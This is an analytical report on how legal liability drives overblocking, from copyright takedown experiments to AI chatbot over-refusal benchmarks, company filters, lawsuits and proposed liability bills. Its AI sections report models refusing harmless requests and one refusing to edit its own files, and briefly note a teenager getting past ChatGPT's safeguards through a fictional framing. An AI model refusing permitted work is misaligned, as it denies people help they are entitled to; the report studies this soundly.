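A creator who appealed and won finished the round with 11 tokens, one who appealed and lost finished with minus 1, and one who accepted the takedown kept 6. Ignoring the chance that the provider would back down first, appealing was worthwhile only for a creator who was at least 58% sure of winning, so the fee discouraged hopeless appeals.

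| Last 15 rounds | Without the appeal body | With the appeal body |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful takedowns, as a share of first decisions | 30% | 19% |
| Items wrongly left up, as a share of first decisions | 12% | 18% |
| Takedowns that creators objected to | 12% | 44% |
| Correct final outcomes | 58% | 75% |
| Provider's average earnings per round | 9.44 tokens | 8.22 tokens |
| Creator's average earnings per round | 7.24 tokens | 8.19 tokens |

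Without the appeal body, providers' error rate rose from 28% in the first 15 rounds to 42% in the last 15, because they learned that removing content was safe. Creators learned that objecting was a waste of tokens. Real users may also refrain from objecting for the same reason, so a shortage of counter-notices is poor evidence that removals are correct.

The appeal body reduced wrongful takedowns, but it did not clearly make providers' judgments more accurate. Their first decisions were significantly more accurate only for easy mazes, where 74% were correct with appeals and 61% without. For difficult mazes, 55% were correct with appeals and 56% without. A rise in items wrongly left up partly offset the fall in wrongful takedowns, although that rise narrowly missed statistical significance.

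Final accuracy rose by 17 percentage points, of which about 6 came from providers' first and revised decisions and 11 from the appeal body. Fiala and Husovec had programmed that body never to make a mistake. A real panel would make some, and a news item might lose its value while waiting for a decision. The game also had no victims, so the players' earnings do not include the harm from items wrongly left up. The experiment is good evidence that people who can recover the cost of an appeal will appeal (creators took 90 of their 97 opportunities), but weaker evidence of how much overblocking would fall outside a laboratory. The EU later adopted a similar mechanism in its Digital Services Act.

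### The 48-hour rule for intimate images

The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives uploaders none of this protection. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove an intimate image, real or AI-made, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. The uploader has no right to a counter-notice, and the Act protects a platform that removes an image in good faith, even if the image later proves to be lawful.

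The same incentives led the Tilburg providers to take content down. The decisions are also difficult because a moderator looking at a nude photograph often cannot tell whether the subject agreed to its publication, or whether the complaint really comes from that person. An adult performer's rival could pose as the performer and demand removal of lawful work.

The case for quick removal is stronger for intimate images than for copyright, however. A film studio that waits a week for a decision loses some sales, but people can copy an intimate image hundreds of times in that week, and no later ruling can make them forget it. If 99 complaints in 100 were genuine, waiting for every uploader to reply would prolong the harm to 99 people to protect one. Uploaders should therefore get their chance to object after removal, as they do under US copyright law.

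Copying the copyright procedure unchanged would be dangerous, though, because a counter-notice gives the sender's name and address to the complainant. One service that Urban and colleagues interviewed described allegedly abusive ex-husbands who filed copyright complaints against their ex-wives' pictures to find out where the women lived. An independent body that kept both sides' details private would avoid this.

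The number of images removed under the Act cannot show whether platforms overblock, because even if it is large, victims may have wanted almost all of those images removed. Researchers would need to check a random sample of complaints, as Urban and colleagues did. That will be harder with intimate images, since nobody should put them in a public archive.

### Doctors whose patients cannot sue

Unlike the takedown studies, research on medical care has compared people who face liability with people who do not. Doctors may order tests or treatments mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits, a habit known as defensive medicine. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, measured this habit in the US Military Health System. Active-duty patients who receive negligent care at a military facility cannot sue, but their family members can sue over care at the same facility, and all patients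 can sue over care at a civilian one.

Patients who choose civilian hospitals may differ from those who choose military ones, so Frakes and Gruber studied closures of hospitals on military bases. The closures forced some active-duty patients and family members to change hospitals, but only the active-duty patients gained the right to sue. Comparing how spending changed in the two groups therefore gives an estimate of the effect of liability.

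Frakes and Gruber found "suggestive evidence" that immunity reduced spending on hospital inpatients by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. In an interview, *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, they said that fewer diagnostic tests appeared to account for much of the difference. If the extra tests did not make patients healthier, they were like needless content removals, in that they protected only the professional.

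The 5% effect is much smaller than the removal rates in the Dutch and Indian tests, but it measures only the difference that liability made, while the removal rates also include anything services would have removed without it. Doctors' incentives also differ from those of websites. Doctors usually protect themselves by doing more for the patient, which takes time and money, and a doctor who refused to treat anyone would have no income. A website can protect itself by deleting a page, which takes almost no time or money. The military result is therefore a reason to doubt that liability always causes a drastic reaction, but it can't be used to predict how a website or an AI provider would behave.

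### Features of a rule that affect removal

Providers can overblock even when the law is clear. Seven of the ten Dutch providers removed a text that carried its date and a statement that it was in the public domain, although the copyright question was simple. Vague terms gave Dara more grounds for complaint in India, and FOSTA's wording frightened website operators, but a clearer law would not have stopped a provider from removing a page it never looked at.

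Asking more of complainants helps only if somebody checks their answers. The Oxford researchers stopped when the American provider requested a declaration. Two of the Dutch providers also required a form, but Nas filled it in with a false address and the telephone number of Rotterdam City Hall, and both providers still told their customer to remove the text.

Services resist bad complaints more often when they lose something by removing content. The appeal body created such a loss artificially. Fiala and Husovec suggest that a service's own business may also create one, as with Google's search engine. European law lets people ask Google to remove outdated or inaccurate results about themselves, and Google disputes many of these requests, perhaps because gaps in its results make the product worse. Google has a poorer record on copyright complaints. This comparison is only suggestive, since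 the penalties and the volume of complaints also differ.

Notice and takedown may also limit the scale of each mistake. In the European tests, services that acted on a false complaint removed one page and regained their protection from liability, and none closed its hosting business. Under FOSTA, removing individual advertisements after complaints would not have guaranteed Craigslist protection, and it closed the whole section. A notice rule seems likely to produce many small errors, while an uncertain threat of liability with no safe harbour can lead a provider to remove an entire category of lawful material at once.

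The evidence is too old to show how often services make these errors now. The test complaints date from 2003 to 2011 and the copyright sample from 2013. Most of the research also concerns copyright. Checking a complaint was expensive when a person had to do it, but a language model can now check a page in seconds and flag a copyright claim as doubtful because the author died in 1887. If researchers repeated the Dutch test today and providers still removed the text, the cost of checking would no longer do much to explain the removals.

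## Refusals by AI systems: model tests and company responses to legal threats

AI models now rarely refuse ordinary questions that merely sound dangerous, but they still refuse many harmless requests in biology and cybersecurity. Tests can show how often models refuse harmless requests, but seldom why. Companies' responses to lawsuits and complaints are better evidence of the causes. After someone sued or complained, companies blocked names, withdrew a model and stopped teenagers from chatting.

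### How researchers count needless refusals

A test of over-refusal needs requests that look risky but are safe to answer. Paul Röttger and colleagues published the first dedicated test, XSTest, in 2023. Its 250 handwritten prompts include a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. A model fails if it refuses because of the word "kill". OR-Bench followed in 2024 with 80,000 prompts. According to *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), OR-Bench's main finding was that models with stronger safety training also tended to refuse more harmless requests.

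A model that answers everything never over-refuses, so researchers also need to measure how often it refuses harmful requests. Weidener and colleagues measured both in protein design, using 47 sets of three matched prompts. In one set, the harmless prompt is a request for a method of designing a protein that binds tightly to EGFR, a human protein that several cancer drugs target. The answer should explain how to choose a starting structure, design the binding surface and check that the new protein does not bind to anything else. The riskiest prompt in the set is much the same, but the target is a toxin on the US government's list of dangerous agents, produced by the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. Because the task barely changes, a difference in refusals should be due to the target.

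The researchers sent each prompt five times to 19 models in May 2026 and used other AI models to judge the answers. They scored each model by subtracting the share of harmless prompts it refused from the share of the riskiest prompts it refused. A model that refused 80% of the riskiest prompts and 10% of the harmless ones would score 0.7. A model that refused everything or nothing would score zero.

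This score counts every refusal of a risky prompt as correct, which is doubtful. A protein that binds to a toxin may neutralise it, so a model could raise its score by refusing to help design an antidote. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 prompts with an explicitly harmful aim and no medical or defensive purpose, which better test whether a model refuses what it should. Eight of the 19 models refused at least 95% of these prompts, while Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 refused about 1%.

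Refusals are also hard to count accurately. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, compared two methods. A search for typical refusal phrases put the refusal rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini at 32.8% across a large set of prompts, but two AI judges that read the whole answers put it at 20.9%, because the model often began with a refusal phrase and then answered. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the phrase search counted too few refusals, 7.0% against the judges' 11.5%, because the model refused in a more conversational way.

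### Scores in 2026

Jordan gave 7,664 prompts from ten public tests to six models in August 2026. The table shows the percentage of prompts each model refused in four of those tests. The first three tests contain prompts that their makers consider harmless, and HarmBench contains harmful ones.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject | HarmBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 | 59.7 |
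| Claude Opus 5, including requests its filter blocked | 1.6 | 23.6 | 28.7 | 94.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5 mini (OpenAI) | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 | 94.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 | 91.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 | 82.2 |

XSTest is now too easy to show much difference between these models, since all of them refused fewer than 3% of its prompts. OR-Bench-Hard and FalseReject still show differences, but their prompts are difficult for models, so Haiku 4.5's 33% refusal rate does not mean it refuses a third of ordinary users' requests.

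The trade-off that OR-Bench found in 2024 remains: models that refused more of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard generally also refused more of the harmful ones in HarmBench. The exception is Gemini 3 Flash, which did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both, so companies can sometimes reduce one error without increasing the other. This comparison leaves out a small number of requests that OpenAI's and Google's own filters stopped. Opus 5 had the lowest over-refusal rate without its filter, but with the filter included its rate was almost the same as GPT-5 mini's.

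Companies also publish their own figures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, covers requests in seven languages and 16 policy areas. Without added instructions, the model refused none of the harmless requests and handled 94.67% of the harmful ones safely. On Anthropic's website, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, it handled 99.53% of harmful requests safely but refused 0.34% of harmless ones. Per 1,000 requests of each kind, the website version gave about 49 fewer harmful answers and three more needless refusals.

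That is a good trade-off if harmful and harmless requests are equally common. If people sent 100 harmless requests on sensitive subjects for every harmful one (an invented ratio), the same instructions would cause about seven needless refusals for each harmful answer they prevented. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what harm the answer would have caused and what the seven people needed.

Anthropic's grading also shows how hard it is to judge which answers are harmful. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and its predecessor on harmful requests came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case the model declined to name an injection dose but explained how to inject more safely. The company counted such detail as a failure, though it acknowledged that many of these answers discouraged drug use and that its grading was deliberately strict. A public health worker might count that answer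 as a success. A company that trains its models to do well on such a test may teach them to withhold advice that protects people.

### Filters outside the model

Many needless refusals come from separate classifiers that companies run, which can stop a request before the model answers. In Jordan's test, the classifier for Opus 5 blocked 794 prompts, 517 of them harmless, while the model itself refused 790. On OR-Bench-Hard, the classifier accounted for 74% of all refusals.

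Anthropic's figure of zero for Fable 5.1 leaves out these blocks, because the company ran the test without the additional safeguard classifiers it uses in production. It said those classifiers would continue to block some harmless uses in cybersecurity "out of an abundance of caution". When it released the earlier Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that it had deliberately made the safeguards stricter than would be ideal. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, found that an older, weaker model, Opus 4.8, answered in Fable 5's place on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions.

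These blocks resemble the case in which a provider refuses every request that a detector flags for a very rare harm. But the harm here is much larger than a bad answer about medicines. Anthropic's stated purpose is to prevent people from using its models to develop biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. Many needless refusals could be justified if they prevented even one such attack. The company gave safety as its reason and did not mention liability, so its filters are poor evidence of how companies respond to lawsuits.

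The filters may also explain much of what Weidener and colleagues found. Refusal rates in their test ranged from under 1% to about 95% on identical prompts, and the model's provider strongly predicted refusal. The odds of refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others, although the more cautious of two calculations gives a range from about 6 to 78. Anthropic's models cited safety policy in the same way in almost all their refusals, which suggests a standard response rather than a judgment about each request.

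Models that refused more prompts were not necessarily better at separating risky prompts from harmless ones. Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the best at this but ranked seventh for refusals overall. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, refused about 95% of all prompts, so it refused at least 84% of the harmless ones.

Weidener and colleagues found no significant difference between American and Asian models in how often they refused harmless prompts. If American lawsuits were the main cause of over-refusal, American models should have refused more often. The result is a reason to doubt a simple legal explanation, but Asian companies also have American customers, and with only ten American and six Asian models, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect.

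### Why refusals have fallen in most subjects

Over-refusal has fallen for everyday questions but remains high where companies fear catastrophic misuse. A change in training probably explains part of the fall. Earlier methods taught models to judge whether a request was acceptable, then either answer or refuse. For GPT-5, released in 2025, OpenAI adopted "safe completions", a training method that rewards the model for giving as much help as it safely can. A person who asks about a dangerous chemical reaction might get an explanation of the risk without the quantities.

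Another experiment by Jordan began with 265 requests for usable material, such as instructions or a script, that models sometimes refused and sometimes answered. When the researchers asked instead for an explanation of the same topic, the models consistently answered 263 of the 265. Current models therefore seldom avoid a whole subject. But an explanation is not always an adequate substitute. For example, someone who needs a message to send to an abusive client gains little from a general account of workplace abuse.

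Warnings have replaced refusals in some areas. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) reports 40,800 tests of six models on 400 books. People had tried to remove half of the books from American libraries or schools. The models declined to discuss these challenged books in only 0.07% of cases, but they added cautionary language 8 to 15 percentage points more often than for the other books. Sexual content was the strongest trigger. An unnecessary warning does much less harm than a refusal, but it may still lead a teenager to think that a novel about gay characters is dangerous.

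Competition is another likely cause. Weidener and colleagues observe that the leading companies now advertise lower rates of needless refusal with each new model. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* describes "keeping unjustified refusals low", though it reports changes from an earlier model, not absolute rates. This supports Spier and Van Loo's view that a company's interest in its customers can limit overblocking. Refusals have stayed low on common subjects even while people sued AI companies.

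Companies have also begun to refuse more requests from some users than from others. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says the model can refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. Most users avoid these stricter rules, but a biologist flagged by mistake could have many legitimate requests refused.

Claude Opus 4.7's ability to separate harmless from risky protein-design prompts fell by 65% from earlier versions, with no improvement in catching the risky ones. In *1GC-7RC* (2026), a test of AI agents on research tasks, the same model sometimes mistook its own working files for suspicious third-party code and refused to edit them. Editing those files carried no legal risk, so a rise in refusals after a lawsuit could likewise be an engineering mistake rather than a response to the lawsuit.

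### Questions about abortion, sex work and trafficking

AI models can start refusing sexual health questions without any public explanation. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes a project that repeatedly tests models on prompts about disputed subjects. The project detected a sudden rise in refusals by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on prompts for pages about abortion. When the researchers ran the prompt for the page titled "Abortion" another 100 times, the model refused explicitly 88 times and avoided answering the other 12.

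OpenAI had announced no change of policy on abortion, and the researchers could only speculate about the cause. The company may have reacted to legal risk, since several American states punish people who help others obtain abortions, or an update may have had an unintended effect. Regular monitoring of this kind could still test whether refusals on a subject increase after a lawsuit, especially if it also covered subjects unrelated to the lawsuit.

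The scores that Jordan, Weidener and Anthropic published do not measure how models respond to sex workers who ask about safety or trafficking survivors who ask for help. Anthropic's child safety results are the closest. Fable 5.1 refused 0.17% of harmless requests in that category on the company's website, compared with 1.35% for Claude Sonnet 5. But a parent's question about grooming is too different from a survivor's question about clearing a prostitution conviction for one result to stand in for the other.

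A researcher could measure this with matched prompts like those in RefusalBench. One request could come from an escort who wants to check whether a new client has a history of violence, and the other from a man who wants to vet clients for a woman he will not allow to leave. A good model would help with the first and refuse the second. A model that refused both would be treating the whole subject as too risky to discuss, as happened with Reddit's escort forum.

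### Names that ended a conversation

At the end of November 2024, ChatGPT users discovered that the name David Mayer made the chatbot display an error message and end the chat. 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer ChatGPT Breaks When Asked About Two Law Professors* reported that this happened wherever the name appeared in a prompt. A teacher who pasted in a class list that included a David Mayer, for example, would have lost the conversation.

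Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* lists five other names with the same effect. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation in 2023 after ChatGPT produced false statements about him. Jonathan Turley, a law professor, complained publicly that year about false claims. Guido Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, wrote about using European privacy law to have ChatGPT's data on him deleted. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor, had made no complaint and did not know why his name was included. Nobody could explain the fifth name, David Faber.

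The legal explanation is strong for Hood. Users noticed that his name broke ChatGPT about a month after he threatened to sue. In an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Ars Technica reporter Benj Edwards traced the practice to a filter that checked the model's output. In a comment under Techdirt's article, Edwards dated the filter to April 2023 and linked it to a settlement with Hood, but Techdirt's writer thought Edwards was speculating. OpenAI said only that one of its tools had flagged David Mayer's name by mistake. The legal explanation is weaker for the other names, and no evidence supports it for Zittrain.

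The filter blocked far more than the false statements Hood objected to. It also stopped true ones, including any account of his work as mayor, and it affected everyone who shared a blocked name. OpenAI could have told the model to look up reliable sources before writing about Hood, which would have been more useful but more expensive and less certain to work. Willison (2024), in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, notes that the problem affected only the ChatGPT apps and not the service OpenAI sells to software developers. The company had evidently left the names in the model and added a cheap filter where the general public would see the model's mistakes.

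### *Walters v. OpenAI*

OpenAI won the first defamation case over a chatbot's output that reached a ruling. The journalist Frederick Riehl had used ChatGPT to research a real lawsuit about firearms. After failing several times to summarise the complaint, ChatGPT invented an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). Walters sued in Georgia in 2023, and Judge Tracie Cason ruled against him before trial on 19 May 2025.

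She gave three reasons, each enough to defeat the claim. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) adds that Walters failed to show that Riehl had believed it. Second, OpenAI had not been at fault. Gibson Dunn, the law firm that represented OpenAI, explains that Walters could not prove even negligence, because the company worked hard to reduce errors and warned users about them. Third, Walters could not recover any damages.

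The ruling gives companies a reason to prevent errors without blocking names. AEI (2025), a think tank that favours free markets, argues that the ruling encourages companies to warn users and invest in accuracy. A negligence rule should have this effect when courts accept precautions that companies can take. But a warning costs almost nothing. If courts accept it as a sufficient precaution, a company has little legal reason to make its model more accurate, and a person who loses a job because an employer believed a false answer may get no compensation.

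Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks little can be learned from the case because the claim was so weak. Riehl already knew that ChatGPT made mistakes, and he didn't publish the accusation. The decision also came from a Georgia trial court, so it does not bind courts elsewhere. A future plaintiff may be able to prove a financial loss and show that a reader believed the output.

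Winning was also expensive, and a company that is confident of winning can still find it cheaper to block a name. Goldman counted at least six lawyers from three firms on OpenAI's side and suspected that at least two of them charged more than $2,000 an hour. If people asked about Brian Hood 10,000 times a year and each answer earned OpenAI 2 cents (both figures are invented), blocking his name would cost the company $200 a year, less than such a lawyer would charge for six minutes.

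Other defamation claims have ended without a ruling. In August 2025, Meta settled with Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, after its chatbot falsely linked him to the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Meta agreed to take his advice on political bias in its AI. Such a settlement shows other companies that these claims can succeed in practice, but it does not establish what the law requires of them.

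### Google's withdrawal of Gemma

Starbuck sued Google in October 2025 over false statements by its models, including Gemma, a small model that developers can download and adapt. On 30 October, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wrote to Google's chief executive that Gemma had generated a false sexual assault allegation against her and supported it with dead links. She called this defamation and told Google to shut the model down until the company could control it. Within about two days, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models.

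Google's stated reason was that non-developers had been using Gemma there to ask factual questions, a use it had never intended. It kept the model available to developers through other routes. The timing makes Blackburn's letter the most likely trigger, but it is impossible to tell how much the threat of liability contributed. Blackburn was both a possible plaintiff and a senator with influence over technology law, and the accusation was embarrassing whether or not she sued.

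Withdrawing Gemma from AI Studio stopped the false answers there, but it also stopped people from using the model there for translation or summaries. The loss was small because Google offered its stronger Gemini models on the same site and developers could still use Gemma elsewhere. Google also gave up very little revenue. The episode fits the prediction that a company will close a marginal product first. It was much milder than the closure of Craigslist's personals, which left users to find another company.

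### Character.AI and teenagers

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, became deeply attached to one of them and killed himself in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed, including claims that treated the app as a defective product. The judge was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's words were speech under the First Amendment, a ruling that could have ended the case early.

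On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators but did not mention Garcia's suit. Other families had also sued by then, the Federal Trade Commission had begun an inquiry into companion chatbots, and senators had introduced a bill on the subject the day before the announcement. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms.

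Legal risk was probably an important cause of the ban, but the suit alone does not seem to have been decisive. The company imposed the ban a year after the suit and five months after the ruling, having first tried narrower measures, including a separate model for teenagers. The ban was also easier for the business because, according to the company, minors were fewer than a tenth of its users.

Not all of the ban was overblocking. The alleged harm came from long, emotionally intense relationships with a character. No single message had to be dangerous, so a filter that checked messages one at a time could miss the harm. But the ban also stopped harmless uses, such as inventing an adventure story or practising a language, and some teenagers may have found comfort in the conversations. Character.AI kept tools for making videos and stories, which preserved some of these benefits. To judge whether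 the remaining loss was justified, researchers would need to know how many young users came to depend on a character and whether those users moved to a service with weaker safeguards after the ban.

### OpenAI after the Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, alleging that the chatbot had discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. According to the complaint, he got past some of its safeguards by pretending he was building a character for a story.

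OpenAI acknowledged in a statement the same day that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. A week later it promised parental controls, which it introduced on 29 September. It also announced a system to estimate users' ages. ChatGPT would not discuss suicide or self-harm with teenagers, even for creative writing, and would treat users as under 18 when their age was uncertain. Adults could correct a mistake by proving their age.

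OpenAI cited people in crisis, not the lawsuit, as its reason for these changes. The dates show that the Raine case at least hastened them. But a child's death, worldwide publicity and a lawsuit all came at once, and any of them could have moved a company to act, so the timing cannot distinguish fear of damages from concern for users.

The measures should also be judged separately. Parental controls restrict only families who choose them. The rule on creative writing affects every teenager who wants to write honestly about a friend's death, but it also blocks the workaround that Raine reportedly used. Treating users of uncertain age as children is clearly broader than the harm requires, because some of them are adults. The right to prove one's age works like an appeal, but using it requires showing identity documents to a company.

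Refusing to talk about suicide can itself be dangerous. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. If ChatGPT ended those conversations, some people would lose the only place where they had mentioned their plans. A response that continues the conversation, avoids discussing methods and gives the number of a crisis line can prevent harm. Liability could encourage such responses if courts examined whether the company had handled the conversation carefully, but it would encourage refusals if any conversation before a suicide became evidence against the company.

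### New suits and looser rules

Legal pressure increased in 2026. On 14 October, the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona, Iowa and West Virginia, announced suits against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states filed separately, but they used the same outside lawyers and their complaints share long identical passages. Many of the claims resemble those Meta settled with states in August. Bernard and Hendrix also describe five new private complaints, including a proposed class action. In another case, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI in California over her daughter's suicide (Law360, *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*).

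These are allegations, and courts may reject many of them, but they still change what a company can expect to pay. State attorneys general have public money and can seek penalties without finding an individual victim, so a company is less protected than it was by the fact that most injured people never sue.

Even so, companies facing suits have sometimes loosened their rules. On 14 October 2025, seven weeks after the Raines sued, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of concerns about mental health. He acknowledged that this had made it less useful to many people who had no such problems. He wrote that OpenAI would now relax the restrictions and allow erotica for age-verified adults, though the company later postponed the erotica. Altman's acknowledgement is unusually direct evidence of overblocking because it came from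 the head of the company.

Anthropic has also loosened some of its filters, though no lawsuit over them prompted the change. Fable 5.1 wrongly blocked fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5 did at launch, and it let all users search source code for security flaws. The company also gives vetted organisations a version with fewer restrictions. In November, Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that it had expanded the programmes through which biologists and security specialists can apply for access.

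As the decision rule predicts, OpenAI and Anthropic both relaxed their rules when they had a better way to tell users or requests apart. Altman said that new safety tools allowed OpenAI to relax the restrictions in most cases, and Anthropic adjusted its classifiers and vetted applicants. Craigslist had no comparable way to sort its personal ads in 2018, and it has never reopened the section.

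## Proposed AI liability rules and what each rewards

OpenAI and Character.AI tightened their rules after families sued them, at a time when it was unclear whether Section 230 protected them from liability for what their models wrote. Section 230 covers only information that someone else provided. A judge can dismiss most claims early if a chatbot's answer counts as someone else's information. If it counts as the company's own, the company can already be liable under ordinary negligence, defamation and product liability law.

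### Whether Section 230 covers a model's answers

The main argument against protecting AI companies from liability is that they help to create their chatbots' answers. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, said in 2023 that the law would be no defence when ChatGPT produced illegal content. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* quotes him and the law professor Jess Miers, who argues that chatbots express their developers' own editorial choices. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, made a similar argument to a Senate committee in March 2026. In his testimony, which the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank, republished as *Learning From Section 230*, he points out that the company selects the training data, fine-tunes the model and sets its parameters. He would still protect a website that merely hosts text its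 users made with AI.

The argument for protecting AI companies is that other people also contribute to the output. The user writes the prompt, the model learned from text that strangers wrote, and the company cannot foresee every answer. A user who tricks a model into defaming a neighbour and then posts the result looks more like the author than the company does. Miers generally thinks Section 230 does not apply, but finds it hard to justify liability when a user deliberately gets around reasonable safeguards. She wants a new immunity designed for AI. Under a bolder argument, the chatbot itself counts as the other party that provided the content. The law professor Eugene Volokh has pointed out that a person libelled by the chatbot would then have nobody to sue.

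Henderson and colleagues think that whether an AI system is protected from liability depends on how it works. They examine four designs: a basic model trained on internet text, a system that only quotes existing passages, one that looks up documents before it writes, and one that developers have trained further on people's feedback. The system that only quotes has the best claim to protection because it is much like a search engine.

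If the law protected a chatbot's quotations but not its original answers, a company could reduce its risk by showing a worried parent a paragraph from a web page, even when a new answer would be more accurate. Companies would also face another version of the moderator's dilemma if courts treated further training as making them more of an author, because the training that makes models safer would also weaken their defence.

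The best-known rulings leave open whether Section 230 protects generative AI. Mark Walters lost to OpenAI under ordinary defamation law, and the judge in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI considered product claims and the First Amendment. In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S.1993, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have excluded generative AI from that protection, but it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Carson still wants Congress to pass such a law. He thinks the text of Section 230 is already clear, but fears that courts will read it too broadly, as he believes they did in *Zeran*. Reason opposes a blanket exclusion because some companies, especially small ones, would decide the legal risk was too great.

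S.1993 would have removed a defence that AI companies may not have, and it would not have created any new claim. Its effect on refusals would therefore have depended on which other laws people could use against those companies.

### Two New Jersey bills

State legislators introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbots in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*. Two New Jersey bills would give companies very different incentives.

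The first, A5607, would make a provider liable for injuries to users even if it had taken all reasonable care in designing and distributing its chatbot. The bill covers general-purpose and customer-service chatbots as well as companions (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). Members introduced it on 5 October 2026, and an Assembly committee approved it two weeks later, 5–1 with one abstention. In mid-November it was before a second committee. The first committee's chair, Joe Danielsen, described the bill as making sure that providers take care not to cause injury (quoted in Pizarro, 2026, *Assembly Committee Passes Chatbot User Protection Bill*). His description fits a negligence rule, which would be much milder than the bill.

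A5607 follows *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model bill from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay. The model bill would make a provider liable for "any injury it caused a user". It does not define injury, and the liability sentence does not mention a defect.

The model bill's lack of a defect requirement matters more than its wording about reasonable care. Strict liability for ordinary products also applies to careful manufacturers, but the injured person must show that the product was defective. A kitchen knife is not defective merely because it can cut someone. The bill also makes chatbots products in product liability actions, so a court might read the same requirement into it, but a cautious company could not rely on that.

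The fixed sums in A5607 are less of a threat than they seem. Users could claim $5,000 per violation, or their actual losses if greater, but only under certain provisions. In the model bill, these are the privacy and disclosure rules, which a company cannot satisfy by refusing questions. The state could also collect $5,000 for each violation of the bill's provisions. Those provisions might include the duty not to injure users, in which case a harmful answer could lead to a penalty as well as damages.

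The second bill is the New Jersey Legislature's *GAI Accountability Act* (2026), or A5090, which was also still in committee in mid-November. It lists specific crimes: murder, assault, theft by deception or extortion, endangering children and creating child sexual abuse material. A provider would owe $20,000 each time it failed to stop its system from doing something that would be one of these crimes if a human did it. It would owe the same penalty if the system gave a user information that facilitated such a crime, in circumstances where a human would be guilty of aiding or abetting. Only the state attorney general could bring a case.

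A5090 protects useful answers in two ways. Information does not count as facilitation if it is publicly accessible elsewhere in a "substantially similar form", and a provider has a defence if it made reasonable efforts to prevent the violation. Without that defence, a provider that earned 2 cents per answer would refuse whenever the chance of a $20,000 penalty exceeded one in a million. The defence could let a provider with good safeguards answer even though some users would still misuse the information. But the bill does not define reasonable efforts, and a summary tailored to one user might not be similar enough to anything already public.

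### The AI LEAD Act and the SAFE AI Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, combines negligence with strict liability. A person could sue an AI developer for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. The developer would also be strictly liable if its system was defective and unreasonably dangerous, even if someone misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way. Federal and state attorneys general could sue too. The bill was still in the Senate Judiciary Committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in January 2027.

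Plaintiffs who allege a defective design would normally have to prove that the developer could have reduced the risk with a reasonable alternative. For a chatbot, the alternative might be a follow-up question, a warning or a referral. But a plaintiff could also argue that the model should have refused. The court would then have to decide whether refusal was a reasonable alternative, and the bill does not require it to consider what other users would lose if the model refused them too.

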